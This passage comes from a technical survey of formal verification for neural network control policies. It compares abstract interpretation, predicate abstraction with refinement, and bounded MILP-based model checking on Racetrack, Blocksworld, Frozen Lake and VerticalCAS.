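| ring | network, ε = 0.25 | 8 min (26%) | 13 min (54%) |

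Neither tool was faster on all maps. With DeepSymbol, the analysis spent most of its time on the controller's code. Larger maps did not always take longer per start cell. With DeepSymbol, the largest map, ring, was the fastest under both kinds of noise, but with Eran it was the slowest under environment noise. The amount of environment noise made little difference to the running time.

The researchers analysed many start cells in parallel on a machine with 48 processor cores. With DeepSymbol and environment noise, analysing a whole map took between 80 minutes and just under four hours. They set no limits on time or memory, so every run ended with a result. Analysing a whole map never needed more than 13.5 GB of memory.

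### How the method compares with enumeration

Christakis and colleagues compare their method with checking every execution path, but not with a search that merges paths when they reach the same state.

A rough calculation suggests that such a search would be much faster on these maps. Analysing the 233 start cells of barto-small at 15 minutes each takes about 58 hours of processor time. If vehicles start at rest, the map has at most 56,700 combinations of position and velocity. Running the network once takes no more than about 10,000 multiplications, so running it on every combination takes fewer than 600 million, which an ordinary processor can do in about a second. Even if moving the vehicle and calculating distances took a hundred times as long as running the network, a single processor would finish the map in a few minutes.

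The difference arises partly because the combined analysis restarts for each start cell. Vehicles from neighbouring cells often pass through the same states, and a merged search examines each of these states only once.

A merged search would also show how precise the combined analysis is. Christakis and colleagues describe it as highly precise because it proves most cells safe, but a red cell can be either a real danger or a false alarm. DeepSymbol left 16 of the 233 cells on barto-small red, and at least 4 of those are known to be safe. If enumeration showed that vehicles can crash from the other 12, the analysis would be nearly perfect. If it showed that all 16 are safe, the network would be safer than the map suggests and the analysis would be less precise.

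Abstract interpretation has an advantage on larger systems, where a single box can cover billions of positions. Racetrack does not test this advantage, because its maps are small and each analysis starts from a single cell.

Starting from a single cell also makes the network easier to analyse. Yang and colleagues found that when the range of inputs is small, many ReLU neurons are always on or always off, so the analyser can keep exact formulas for them. With a wider range, more neurons could be either on or off, and the bounds are looser. The Racetrack results therefore do not show how precise the method would be when analysing many start cells at once.

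Another open question is how well the analysis works on larger networks. All the policies have the same structure, with 64 neurons in each hidden layer. In a larger network, the analyser has to bound more neurons, and the bounds may become looser with each layer.

### Rounding errors

The combined proof is sound only if its network analyser is sound. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) shows that verifiers that neglect rounding errors can wrongly declare a network safe, and that an attacker can exploit this systematically. Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports that most leading network verifiers use abstract interpretation to bound neurons, and that a significant gap remains between the soundness of the theory and that of the implementations.

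*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example of how rounding can break a mathematical property. The function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing would therefore not hold for the program.

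To close this gap, a network analyser has to widen its bounds enough to cover every rounding error.

### Verifiers that read the network as ordinary code

If engineers translate the network into C, a single software verifier can check the whole program, including its rounding, without converting sets between two analysers.

Software verifiers have so far performed poorly on neural network code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* presents NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that contain whole networks or parts of them. The largest network has about 170,000 parameters. Each program has an assertion that is known in advance to hold or fail. On average, eight leading software verifiers returned a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and no verdict for the rest.

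The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time. They only partly support C's mathematical functions, so the researchers supplied explicit code for these functions, but this helped little.

The wrong verdicts matter more than the missing ones, because a tool that wrongly reports "safe" gives the user false confidence. A user who gets no verdict at least knows that there is no proof.

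These results only indirectly support the decision by Christakis and colleagues to leave the network to a specialised analyser. The benchmark's largest category has 296 programs on reinforcement learning, but all its properties have the form "if the input is in this set, the output is in that set", so they concern a single call to a network. A program like Racetrack is likely to be even harder to verify, because it calls its network up to 50 times and has to track the vehicle between calls.

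The tools may improve. After the first version of the benchmark appeared, most of the verifiers got much better at it between 2023 and 2024. The second version, released in late 2025, has had a more moderate effect so far. It has been among the official tasks of SV-COMP, the largest annual competition for software verifiers, since the 2026 edition.

### Related work on whole systems

Networks inside larger systems are also studied outside program analysis. The *ARCH-COMP25 category report* (Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a friendly competition between tools that verify physical systems steered by neural networks. These tools work on mathematical models in which quantities such as position and speed change continuously, so they can handle motion that a grid cannot represent. They do not analyse a controller's C code.

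*Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (2022) builds on the idea that safety depends on the network and the surrounding code together. It cites Christakis and colleagues as an example of verifying such programs after training. Its own method includes the safety requirement for the whole program in training.

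## Grouping states by predicates and refining the groups

Abstract interpretation describes sets of states in a form that the user chooses in advance, such as boxes. If that form is too coarse, the proof fails. *Predicate abstraction*, which Graf and Saïdi introduced in 1997, groups states by which conditions on a list they satisfy. If a proof fails because two different states are in the same group, the analysis can add a condition that separates them and try again.

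### From conditions to groups

A *predicate* is a condition that is either true or false in each state, such as "position at least 8". States with the same truth value for every predicate in the list form a group, and the analysis treats each group as a single state. A list of n predicates gives at most 2ⁿ groups, and often far fewer, because many combinations of truth values are impossible. For example, no position is at least 9 but not at least 8.

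The analysis allows a move from one group to another if at least one state in the first group has a successor in the second. This over-approximates the system's behavior, so some paths through the groups may be impossible in reality. The vehicle can enter a group in one state when the next move on the path is possible only from another.

The corridor with od = 2 shows how this happens. Noise can occur in cells 0 to 7, the vehicle starts at (6, 2), and speeds range from 0 to 2. Suppose the list contains only "position at least 8" and "speed at least 2". The 30 combinations of cell and speed then fall into four groups, and a crash counts as a fifth.

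| Group | Groups the vehicle can move to |
|---|---|
| cells 0–7, speed 2 | all four groups in this column |
| cells 0–7, speeds 0–1 | the same group; cells 8–9, speeds 0–1 |
| cells 8–9, speed 2 | cells 8–9, speeds 0–1; crash |
| cells 8–9, speeds 0–1 | the same group |

From the start group, "cells 0–7, speed 2", a failed braking action leads to "cells 8–9, speed 2", and the next move can hit the wall. This is a false alarm because the real vehicle enters the second group at (8, 2), where it can still stop, while the crash starts from (9, 2).

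Adding the thresholds "position at least 6", "at least 7" and "at least 9" removes the false alarm. The vehicle can now reach only these groups:

| Group | Groups the vehicle can move to |
|---|---|
| cell 6, speed 2 | cell 7, speeds 0–1; cell 8, speed 2 |
| cell 7, speeds 0–1 | the same group; cell 8, speeds 0–1 |
| cell 8, speed 2 | cell 9, speeds 0–1 |
| cell 8, speeds 0–1 | the same group |
| cell 9, speeds 0–1 | the same group |

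None of the five groups leads to a crash, so the corridor is safe. Together they contain exactly the eight states that enumeration found.

The proof needs all three new thresholds. Without the threshold at 9, (8, 2) and (9, 2) stay in the same group. Without the threshold at 7, the start group also contains (7, 2), and one failed braking action leads from there to (9, 2). Without the threshold at 6, the start group contains (5, 2), and two failed braking actions lead from there to (9, 2).

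Using five groups instead of eight states is a small saving, but the saving can be much larger when there are many start states. Suppose the corridor has a million cells and the vehicle may start in any of them at speed 0 or 1. Enumeration has to visit two million states, while predicate abstraction needs only the predicate "speed at least 2". The policy never accelerates, so a slow vehicle stays in the slow group, and it cannot hit the wall because braking always works in the last two cells.

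### Keeping only the moves the network makes

Ordinary predicate abstraction lets the agent take any action. In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues introduced *policy predicate abstraction*, which keeps a move from one group to another only if the network chooses an action that leads to the second group in at least one state of the first.

Their models describe movement with rules, each of which has an action l, a *guard* g (the condition under which the rule applies), and an *update* u that calculates the next state. Several rules can share an action, so the model can include noise. In the corridor, "brake" has one rule for success and one for failure, and the guard of the failure rule is "position at most 7".

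For groups A and A′, a policy π and an action l, the abstraction contains a move from A to A′ exactly if some rule (g, l, u) and some state s satisfy

s ∈ A, g(s) is true, u(s) ∈ A′ and π(s) = l.

A single state has to meet all four requirements. This prevents the false alarm described earlier, in which an analysis grouped (7, 1) with (7, 0) and let the vehicle move from (7, 1) to cell 8. Within this group, the policy keeps the vehicle's speed unchanged only at (7, 0), where the vehicle stays in cell 7.

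To find out whether a suitable state exists, the tool sends a query to a constraint solver. For the move that caused the false alarm, with position p and speed v before the step and p′ and v′ after it, the query is:

```
0 ≤ p ≤ 9,  0 ≤ v ≤ 2         the vehicle is in the corridor
p ≤ 7,  v ≥ 2                 it is in the first group
p ≤ 7                         braking can fail here
p′ = p + v,  v′ = v           braking fails
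8 ≤ p′ ≤ 9,  v′ ≥ 2           it arrives in the second group
score(brake) > score(keep)    the network chooses to brake
```

The solver can return the state p = 6, v = 2, which shows that the move exists. Such a state is called a *witness*.

The last line of the query requires the most computation because it stands for constraints that describe every neuron in the network. Each ReLU neuron has two cases, depending on whether its input is negative, so two hidden layers of 64 neurons have up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases. But each query covers only one decision, so it needs only one copy of the network.

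The tool also has to find which groups to check, since any group could in principle be the next one. It sets the predicates to true or false one at a time and uses simple implications to skip impossible combinations. For example, after setting "position at least 9" to true, it doesn't try setting "position at least 8" to false.

### Avoiding the expensive queries

Vinzent and colleagues reduce the computation by first trying easier versions of the query, with fewer or looser requirements. If an easier version has no solution, neither does the full query.

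Some of these tests leave out part of the query. One drops the network and checks whether any state in the first group could move to the second. Another drops the movement and checks whether the network chooses the action in any state of the first group. If it doesn't, the tool can skip all moves under that action. Two further tests check whether a rule applies in any state of the group, one with the network and one without it.

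A different test keeps the whole query but lets positions and speeds be fractions. This makes it suitable for Marabou, a solver built for ReLU networks. If Marabou finds no solution, the move does not exist. If it finds one that uses only whole numbers, the move exists.

A fractional solution, such as speed 1.5, is inconclusive because the network might brake at 1.5 but not at 1 or 2. The tool then runs Marabou twice more, once with v ≤ 1 and once with v ≥ 2. It keeps splitting until it finds a whole-number solution or rules out every case. This procedure, called *branch and bound*, gives an exact answer without a general-purpose solver.

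Branch and bound made the method practical. With the general-purpose solver Z3 alone, the analysis finished in only a few of the settings tested. Running Marabou first and leaving the undecided queries to Z3 was faster but still ineffective. Accepting fractional solutions was only slightly faster than branch and bound, and it would add moves that do not exist.

In the technical report accompanying their 2022 paper, Vinzent and colleagues found that adding the easier tests of single actions and rules could save time with a long list of predicates but usually took longer overall with a short one. With few predicates, the groups are large, so even a partial query about the network takes a long time.

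### Finding the predicates automatically

In the 2022 experiments, the researchers supplied the predicates by hand. A year later, Vinzent and colleagues automated this step with *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, an established method for ordinary programs that they extended to networks. It starts with an empty list and repeats the following steps:

1. Search the groups for a path to an unsafe state. If there is none, the system is safe.
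2. Replay the path from a real start state, ignoring the network. If no start state can follow the same rules to an unsafe state, the grouping of movements is to blame. Add predicates and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, run the network on each state of the replayed path. If it chooses the required action every time, the system is unsafe.
4. If it chooses a different action somewhere, the grouping of the network's decisions is to blame. Add predicates and return to step 1.

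In the corridor example, the movements rule out the path to the wall. With the two original predicates, that path is "braking fails, then works". From (6, 2), these steps lead to (8, 2) and then (9, 1), so the vehicle does not crash. The tool then works backwards from the crash and calculates the *weakest precondition* of each step, which is what must be true before the step for the crash to follow.

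Successful braking moves the vehicle v − 1 cells, so before the last step the condition for a crash is

p + (v − 1) ≥ 10.

The failed action before it moves the vehicle v cells and leaves its speed unchanged, so before the first step the condition is

(p + v) + (v − 1) ≥ 10.

At speed 2, these conditions become p ≥ 9 and p ≥ 7, which are two of the missing thresholds.

The next search finds a longer path, "braking fails, fails again, then works". From (6, 2), the first failure leads to (8, 2), where braking cannot fail. The tool therefore works backwards again, this time from the guard of the second failure, p ≤ 7. Before the first failure, this condition becomes p + v ≤ 7, which is p ≤ 5 at speed 2. This is equivalent to the missing threshold at 6, and the next search finds no path to a crash.

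To see how the network's decisions can be the cause, suppose there is no noise and the vehicle starts at (7, 2). The policy's one defect is that it keeps its speed at (6, 2) instead of braking. The two original predicates put (6, 2) and (7, 2) in the same group, so the search finds the path "keep speed, then brake, crash". A vehicle that followed this path from (7, 2) would move to (9, 2) and hit the wall. But the policy brakes at (7, 2), so the real vehicle stops in cell 8.

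Vinzent and colleagues compare two ways to add predicates in such a case. *Witness splitting* separates the real state from the witness, the state where the network did choose the required action. Here the witness is (6, 2), and the two states differ only in position, so the new predicate is p > 6. *Concretization exclusion* separates the real state from every other state. For (7, 2) it adds p ≤ 6, p ≥ 8, v ≤ 1 and v ≥ 3, although only the first is useful here. In general, concretization exclusion adds two predicates per variable, while witness splitting adds at most one.

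Step 3 checks only one replayed path, even though another start state might follow the same path to a real crash. A full check would need a copy of the network for every step, which the method is designed to avoid. The researchers prove that the loop still reaches a correct verdict after finitely many rounds, because each round separates at least two states that were in the same group and the number of states is finite.

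The tool speeds up each round in two ways. It reuses answers from earlier rounds, since a move that was impossible between two large groups is also impossible between parts of them. It also searches first in groups where few predicates differ from the values that the unsafe condition requires. On one task with eight blocks, this reduced the running time from eight hours to under three minutes.

### Comparison with enumeration and bounded checking

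The 2022 experiments by Vinzent and colleagues cover four kinds of task:

- *Racetrack* uses the barto-small map, with 1,000 randomly chosen start states and no noise.
- *Blocksworld* is a task of stacking 6 or 8 blocks, where a move can fail. A state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table.
- *The 8-puzzle* is a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles, where moves can also fail. Certain tiles must not enter certain positions.
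- *Transport* is a task of driving 15 packages across a bridge, and the truck must not carry more than one package over it at a time.

All the networks have two hidden layers with 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. In Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, failed moves raise a cost, which some networks take into account and others ignore. Every run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

The researchers compared their method with explicit enumeration and with *bounded model checking*, which tests a whole sequence of steps with one solver query and lengthens the sequence until it finds an unsafe run. The table gives the results for these two other methods. Where it lists three values, they are for 16, 32 and 64 neurons.

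| Task | Enumeration | Longest sequence checked in 12 hours | Shortest unsafe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | under 1 second | 12, 11 and 7 steps | 3 steps, found in 37, 40 and 317 seconds |
| 6 blocks, with costs | out of memory | 6, 5 and 4 steps | none found |
| 8 blocks, without costs | out of memory | 5, 5 and 4 steps | none found |
| 8-puzzle, without costs | out of memory | 7, 3 and 0 steps | 2 steps, found in 73 seconds (16 neurons only) |
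| 8-puzzle, with costs | out of memory | 3, 3 and 0 steps | none found |
| Transport | out of memory | 2, 1 and 0 steps | 1 step, found in 57 seconds (16 neurons) and 5.7 hours (32 neurons) |

Enumeration clearly works better than policy predicate abstraction on Racetrack. The abstraction proved nothing there until the list contained every possible threshold, at which point each group was a single state. The researchers added thresholds for all four variables at the same time, so this does not show that every proof on Racetrack needs the full list. A list tailored to the map might be shorter, as in the corridor, where 5 of the 11 possible thresholds are enough.

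Bounded checking works better when an unsafe state is only a few steps away, but it cannot prove safety beyond the number of steps it has checked. Policy predicate abstraction is the better method for the larger tasks that are safe. In Blocksworld, it proved every start group safe once the predicates described everything except the costs. In the 8-puzzle, it did so for 4,839 of 4,900 start groups.

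These successes depended on a suitable list of predicates. With too few predicates, the groups were large and queries about the network were slow, but the number of groups grew exponentially as predicates were added. The running time was lowest at an intermediate length, which the researchers found by trying lists of different lengths.

The experiments also show that a policy can make verification easier. With a long list of predicates, the analysis was faster with the network than without it, because the agent could reach fewer groups of states. The networks were small, however, and a larger one could make the analysis slower.

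The Racetrack results do not carry over directly to the C program by Christakis and colleagues. According to the technical report, Vinzent and colleagues check for walls only at the end of each move, so a fast vehicle can jump over them. They also leave out noise because with it a crash would always be possible, at least if every action failed. Their networks take only the state variables as input, whereas the networks in the C program also receive distances to goals and obstacles. Vinzent and colleagues' model would need extra variables and rules to include these distances.

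### Comparison with nuXmv

Vinzent and colleagues left Racetrack out of their 2023 experiments because enumeration handles it easily. They kept the other tasks, added a version with four blocks, and compared their tool with nuXmv, an advanced general-purpose model checker. nuXmv has no built-in support for neural networks, so they translated each network into ordinary constraints. They used the same time and memory limits as before.

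Of the 27 combinations of task and network, the new tool with witness splitting proved 14 safe, found an unsafe run in 6, and reached no verdict on 7. None of the six methods tried in nuXmv proved any policy safe. Two of them, including nuXmv's closest equivalent to the new method, never finished.

nuXmv did better on the six unsafe policies. Two of its methods found an unsafe run in every case, and its fastest method beat witness splitting on three of the six.

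| Task | Neurons per layer | Length of unsafe run | Witness splitting | Fastest nuXmv method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, without costs | 16 | 2 steps | 281 s | 17 s |
| 8 blocks, with costs | 16 | 2 steps | 169 s | 8 s |
| 8-puzzle, with costs | 16 | 4 steps | 8,039 s | 811 s |
| Transport | 16 | 1 step | 1.3 s | 246 s |
| Transport | 32 | 1 step | 64 s | 1,500 s |
| Transport | 64 | 1 step | 1.4 s | 16 s |

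In all six cases, the fastest nuXmv method was a form of bounded checking. None of the unsafe runs has more than four steps, so the results do not show how either tool would perform on a crash that happens much later. An engineer who doesn't know whether a policy is safe could run both tools at the same time.

Proofs of safety took from 9 seconds for four blocks to almost 12 hours for the 8-puzzle. They often took much longer for larger networks. For six blocks without costs, the times were 255, 281 and 5,934 seconds for 16, 32 and 64 neurons. Although these networks are all small, the tool failed on most of the eight-block tasks.

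The proofs needed between 9 and 72 rounds of refinement, but the network's decisions caused only 2 to 14 of them. Most rounds dealt with movements, since an empty list contains no information about how the agent moves. The exception was Transport, where one network's decisions caused 20 of 22 rounds. The researchers suspect that the tool was trying one start state after another until it found one that led to a real unsafe run.

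Concretization exclusion was faster than witness splitting on 11 of the 27 combinations, most of them easy. Witness splitting solved three more.

### Choosing better predicates

Witness splitting adds a threshold for every variable in which the two states differ, even if the network's decision depends on only one of them. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to add thresholds only for the variables that affect the decision.

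Their method starts at the witness and lets some variables move part of the way towards the other state while it holds the rest fixed. If Marabou proves that the network's choice cannot change, the variables that moved are irrelevant. The method repeats this for larger and smaller distances until it finds the shortest distance at which one or more variables matter. It then adds thresholds only for those variables.

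The researchers also tried placing the threshold at the witness, halfway between the two states, or at the distance where the decision could first change. As a baseline, they chose both the variables and the thresholds at random.

They ran seven versions ten times each on 18 combinations of task and network. Sixteen of these were solved by at least one version. Of those 16, versions of the new method had the lowest average time on 7, versions that used all variables on 5, a simple measure of how strongly each variable affects the network's scores on 3, and random choice on 1. On 9 of the 16, all seven versions had average times of the same order of magnitude.

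The new method added fewer predicates per round but needed more rounds. With six blocks, no costs and 16 neurons, the average number of predicates added because of the network's decisions fell from 18 to 10, while the number of such rounds rose from 4 to 8. The final list had 38 predicates in both cases, because the tool added more predicates about movements instead.

Vinzent and colleagues call the results inconclusive and suspect that the tasks are too small to show a difference. The running times also varied widely between runs. For each version, the standard deviation was the same order of magnitude as the average on at least half of the solved combinations. The comparison with nuXmv gives only one time per method and network, so small differences may be due to chance.

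### Policies that stop and policies made of trees

In these models, a network can choose an action that is impossible in the current state, such as moving a tile off the edge of the puzzle. The run then stops and cannot reach an unsafe state. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) removes this loophole by making the policy take the highest-rated action that is possible in the current state.

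One 8-puzzle network with 32 neurons per layer was safe under the old rule but unsafe under the new one, so it had been safe only because it stopped. Racetrack does not have this problem, because all nine accelerations are always possible.

The new rule makes the queries harder to solve. For every other action, each query needs a condition that the action either has a lower score or is impossible. A direct translation worked only on the smallest tasks, so Vinzent and Hoffmann had to simplify the queries. For four blocks and the smallest network, this cut the time from 8,550 to 17 seconds. Some larger tasks still took a long time. With six blocks and a network of the same size, the time was over six hours, compared with 98 seconds under the old rule.

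They also changed the property so that a run ends when it reaches a goal. Earlier versions could classify a policy as unsafe because of something that happened after it finished its task.

The method also works for policies that are not neural networks, as long as a solver can answer the query about the policy's choice. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues apply it to policies that add up the results of many decision trees. They trained these policies to imitate neural ones and used a solver made for trees. The tree policies performed about as well as the networks on these tasks and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. Engineers who can choose the type of policy could therefore make the proof much easier by using trees.

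Jain and colleagues also verify a robot whose position can take any value within a range, so its states cannot be enumerated. A separate 2026 extension adds probabilities.

### Signs of trouble

Refinement always ends in theory if the number of states is finite, but it can take longer than any practical time limit. Some runs in the 2023 experiments by Vinzent and colleagues did not finish, apparently for two different reasons.

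For eight blocks without costs and 64 neurons per layer, the tool completed only 5 rounds in 12 hours and had just 14 predicates. It probably completed so few rounds because the individual queries were too slow, since the groups were large and the solver had to consider the network over a wide range of inputs. Starting with a list of useful predicates instead of an empty one, or using a smaller network, could help.

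For the 8-puzzle with costs and 32 neurons, the tool completed 34 rounds and reached 86 predicates without a verdict. The number of groups is a likely cause here. The researchers put the practical limit at around 80 predicates, although two of their proofs needed more than 120.

If refinement produces a long series of thresholds for the same variable, such as p ≥ 7, p ≥ 8 and p ≥ 9, the tool may be separating states one at a time. This can happen when the network's decision depends on a combination of variables. Suppose a policy brakes whenever p + v is at least 8. The predicate p + v ≥ 8 describes this exactly, but the refinement for network decisions adds only thresholds for single variables, so it needs a different position threshold for each speed. An engineer who recognises the pattern can add the combined predicate by hand.

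If the groups shrink to single states, the method becomes a slow form of enumeration that uses solver queries instead of simple runs of the network. This happened on Racetrack. Engineers can detect it by comparing the number of groups with an estimate of the number of states, such as the limit of 56,700 for barto-small. If the states fit into memory, enumerating them is better. If positions can take any value, the groups may never shrink to single states, and refinement can continue forever.

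## Encoding a fixed number of steps as constraints

Unlike predicate abstraction, bounded model checking puts k moves into a single solver query, so that any solution is an execution that crashes within k steps. It avoids the false alarms that come from grouping states, but the query grows with every step.

### Unrolling the loop

A program reuses the same variables in every round of its loop. A solver needs a separate copy for each step, such as p₀ and v₀ for the start and p₁ and v₁ for the state after one step. Writing the loop out in this way is called *unrolling*. For k steps, the constraint problem is

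Start(s₀) and Step(s₀, s₁) and … and Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and (Crash(s₁) or … or Crash(sₖ)).

Each Step contains the network, the noise and the rules of movement. In the corridor with od = 1, noise can occur in cells 0 to 8. Let bₜ be 1 if the policy brakes at step t and 0 if it keeps the speed, and let nₜ be 1 if noise cancels the action. The constraints for one step are

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − bₜ if nₜ = 0,

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ and pₜ ≤ 8 if nₜ = 1,

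pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + vₜ₊₁.

nₜ is a free variable, so each noisy step creates a branch. With k = 1 there is no solution, because the vehicle gets no further than cell 8. With k = 2 the solver finds n₀ = n₁ = 1, which takes the vehicle from (6, 2) through (8, 2) into the wall. With od = 2, the condition for noise becomes pₜ ≤ 7, and there is no solution for any k.

Encoding network noise requires a binary variable for each acceleration, with the condition that the acceleration's confidence exceeds ε. Confidence values that add up to 1 usually come from an exponential function, which linear constraints can only approximate.

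### One neuron as linear constraints

A common tool for such problems is a *mixed-integer linear programming* (MILP) solver, which searches for values that satisfy a list of linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums in a network are linear, but ReLU is not, because its slope changes at zero.

Suppose a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Four linear constraints and a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, then describe its output x = ReLU(z) exactly:

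x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ uδ, x ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

One neuron in the corridor's braking network computes ReLU(v − 1). For speeds from 0 to 2, l = −1 and u = 1, so the last two constraints become x ≤ δ and x ≤ z + 1 − δ.

- At speed 2, z = 1. Setting δ = 0 would require x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1, which is impossible. Setting δ = 1 leaves only x = 1.
- At speed 0, z = −1. Setting δ = 1 would require x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 0, which is impossible. Setting δ = 0 leaves only x = 0.

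The solver usually begins by letting δ take fractional values. The constraints then give x the same upper bound as DeepPoly. If this looser problem has no solution, neither does the exact one. Otherwise, the solver uses branch and bound, fixing δ at 0 in one subproblem and at 1 in the other. In the worst case, the number of subproblems doubles with each neuron.

If the bounds show that z cannot change sign, the neuron needs no δ. Tools therefore calculate the tightest bounds they can before calling the solver.

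No known method avoids exponential growth in every case. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete even for a single call, as Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) note in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*. For networks with smooth functions such as the sigmoid, they know of no algorithm that always ends with a correct answer. They prove that whether one exists depends on a question about the exponential function that has been open since the 1950s.

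### The size of the problem for Racetrack

Christakis and colleagues describe the Racetrack network as having four layers, with 64 neurons in each hidden layer. The network has two hidden layers if the four layers include both input and output, or three if they leave out the input layer. The table gives an estimate for each case.

| Purpose of the yes-or-no variables | Per step | Over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
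| ReLU neurons, two hidden layers | 128 | 6,400 |
| ReLU neurons, three hidden layers | 192 | 9,600 |
| Choosing the highest of nine scores | 9 | 450 |
| Environment noise | 1 | 50 |

The obstacles and the cells along each move need further variables. Even 6,400 variables have about 10¹⁹²⁷ combinations of values, while the smallest map has at most 56,700 combinations of position and velocity.

This is an upper limit on the solver's work. If the vehicle has a single start state and there is no noise, the start state determines every value, so the solver only has to simulate one run. With many start states or noisy steps, the variables can take more than one value. In the experiments by Vinzent and colleagues, which used many start states, bounded checking covered at most 12 steps of Racetrack.

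Analyses that accept over-approximation can cover more steps. Zhou and Tripakis ran one such tool, NNV, on a point moving through a two-dimensional maze, controlled by a network of 2 × 1024 neurons. NNV analyzed 50 steps in a few seconds. In some of their other tests, NNV failed to prove safety because its over-approximation was too coarse.

### Neural agents in uncertain environments

*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) presents a general form of this method for systems with noise. The 2021 journal version makes the encoding more efficient and adds a second test case.

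Their model has three parts:

- The *agent* is a function from states to actions, built from one or more ReLU networks. It has no memory.
- The *environment* has a set of states, which may be real numbers, and a function that returns the possible next states after each action. There may be at most b of them.
- The *start set* can contain infinitely many states, provided that linear constraints describe it.

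The environment's function must be *piecewise linear*, which means that it consists of linear pieces, as ReLU does.

Users write properties in a bounded version of computation tree logic (CTL), which describes branching futures. AXᵏ φ means that φ holds after k steps in every execution, and EXᵏ φ means that it does so in at least one. Crash avoidance for three steps is written AX¹ safe ∧ AX² safe ∧ AX³ safe. Users can also nest the operators, so AX¹ EX¹ φ means that whatever happens in the first step, φ can still hold after the second.

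To check a property, the tool encodes its negation and searches for a solution. For crash avoidance, a solution is a path from an allowed start state to an unsafe state.

### What an algorithm can decide

Without a step limit, no algorithm can answer every question about such systems. Akintunde and colleagues argue this by building a system that imitates a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The system stores the tape as the digits of two numbers, one for each side of the reading position. If the number for the right side is 0.21, multiplying it by 10 gives 2.1, so the next symbol is 2 and 0.1 remains. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a system eventually reaches a given state could tell whether any program halts, which is impossible.

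*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) disputes one step of this proof. The system has to round down to extract the 2 from 2.1, but the output of a ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot reproduce the jump that rounding down makes at each whole number.

The objection is correct for rounding in general, but the proof looks repairable. The tape uses only the symbols 0, 1 and 2, so the number never lies between 0.23 and 1 or between 1.23 and 2. A ReLU network's output can rise gradually across these gaps and return the right digit for every tape. Hosseini and colleagues also give a proof for agents with memory, using earlier results that recurrent networks can simulate a Turing machine.

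Neither proof applies to a finite grid with a memoryless policy, because both require infinitely many possible states. Enumeration on a finite grid always ends, given enough time and memory.

With a step limit, the problem is decidable but can still be very hard. Akintunde and colleagues show that bounded crash avoidance is coNP-complete. A violation is easy to check because it consists of a start state and one path. However, no known method can always quickly find such a path or confirm that none exists.

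Checking properties that combine AX and EX is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof uses logical formulas with "for all" and "there exists". The environment sets one logical variable to true or false in each step, AX expresses "for all", EX expresses "there exists", and the network evaluates the formula. The upper limit on the difficulty is *coNEXPTIME*, which follows from the size of the encoding, since it may need a copy of the constraints for each of up to bᵏ paths.

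### One large problem or many small ones

Akintunde and colleagues compare two ways to handle the branches. The *monolithic* algorithm encodes them all in one MILP problem, with yes-or-no variables that select a successor at each step. The *compositional* algorithm creates a separate problem for each sequence of outcomes. With three outcomes per step, ten steps give up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. Each of these problems is smaller than the monolithic one, and the tool can discard many of them using bounds alone. It can solve the rest one after another or in parallel, and it stops when one has a solution.

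They tested both on a 3 × 3 version of Frozen Lake with holes in two opposite corners. The network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The table shows how long it took to prove that the agent avoids the holes for a given number of steps.

| Steps | Monolithic | Compositional, one problem at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 s | 0.2 s |
| 6 | 241 s | 1.2 s |
| 8 | 3,476 s | 10 s |
| 10 | over an hour | 111 s |

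The monolithic algorithm was slow because its bounds had to cover all three successors at once, which loses precision in the same way as joining two branches in an interval analysis. The compositional algorithm followed each sequence separately, so the agent's exact tile was known. Running it in parallel made no difference because bounds ruled out every problem before the solver was needed.

The agent could not guarantee reaching the goal at any of the step counts tested. No policy could, because at least one of the three possible moves from the start corner runs into the edge and leaves the agent where it is, and in the worst case this happens at every step.

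Enumeration would be much faster here, since the lake has only nine tiles.

The other test uses VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. Enumeration cannot handle this test because altitude and speed are real numbers. VerticalCAS has nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Another aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's own, which is descending towards it. The property requires the two aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds.

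At a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stayed outside the 100-foot limit for all ten seconds tested. At 22.5 feet per second, the tool found a run in which the separation shrank to 97.7 feet after three seconds, even though the pilot followed every instruction. The aircraft were still 22 seconds from passing each other, so this was not yet a near collision.

This time the monolithic algorithm was usually faster, because the bounds stayed tight. For ten steps at 19.5 feet per second, it took 0.5 seconds, while the compositional algorithm took 170. Cases close to the boundary between safe and unsafe were much harder. At 40 feet per second, ten steps took 29 minutes with the monolithic algorithm and 53 with the compositional one, or 36 when the compositional one ran in parallel.

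The proofs cover only three accelerations for each instruction that requires a change of speed. A real pilot could choose a value in between.

### Agents with memory

A *recurrent* network passes some numbers from one call to the next, so its action can depend on earlier inputs. The composite system's state must then include these numbers. Since they are usually real numbers, enumerating the states is rarely possible, but unrolling only needs extra variables for each step.

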